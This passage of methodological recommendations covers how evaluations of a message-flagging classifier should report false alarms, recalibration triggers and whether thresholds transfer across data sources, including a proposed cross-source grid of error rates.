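- The report should say what one false alarm means: a flagged message, a stopped task or a referral to a second classifier.
- If the developer plans to monitor and recalibrate, the report should say what triggers it, how often the trigger fires without any change, and who labels the new data.

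The most informative addition would be a grid like the one in *Confidently Wrong*, with a threshold set on each source and tested on all the others. It would show both error rates next to those for a threshold retuned on each target. If retuning restores acceptable recall within the false-alarm limit, the operator mainly needs a sample of local traffic; otherwise, the operator needs a different detector.

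The spread of false-alarm rates across the grid also matters. If a 5% false-alarm limit produces rates between 3% and 7% on a dozen varied sources, a reader has some reason to expect a similar rate on the next one. If the rates range from under 1% to 30%, as they did across the studies described earlier, the reader should assume that the published threshold won't transfer without recalibration.
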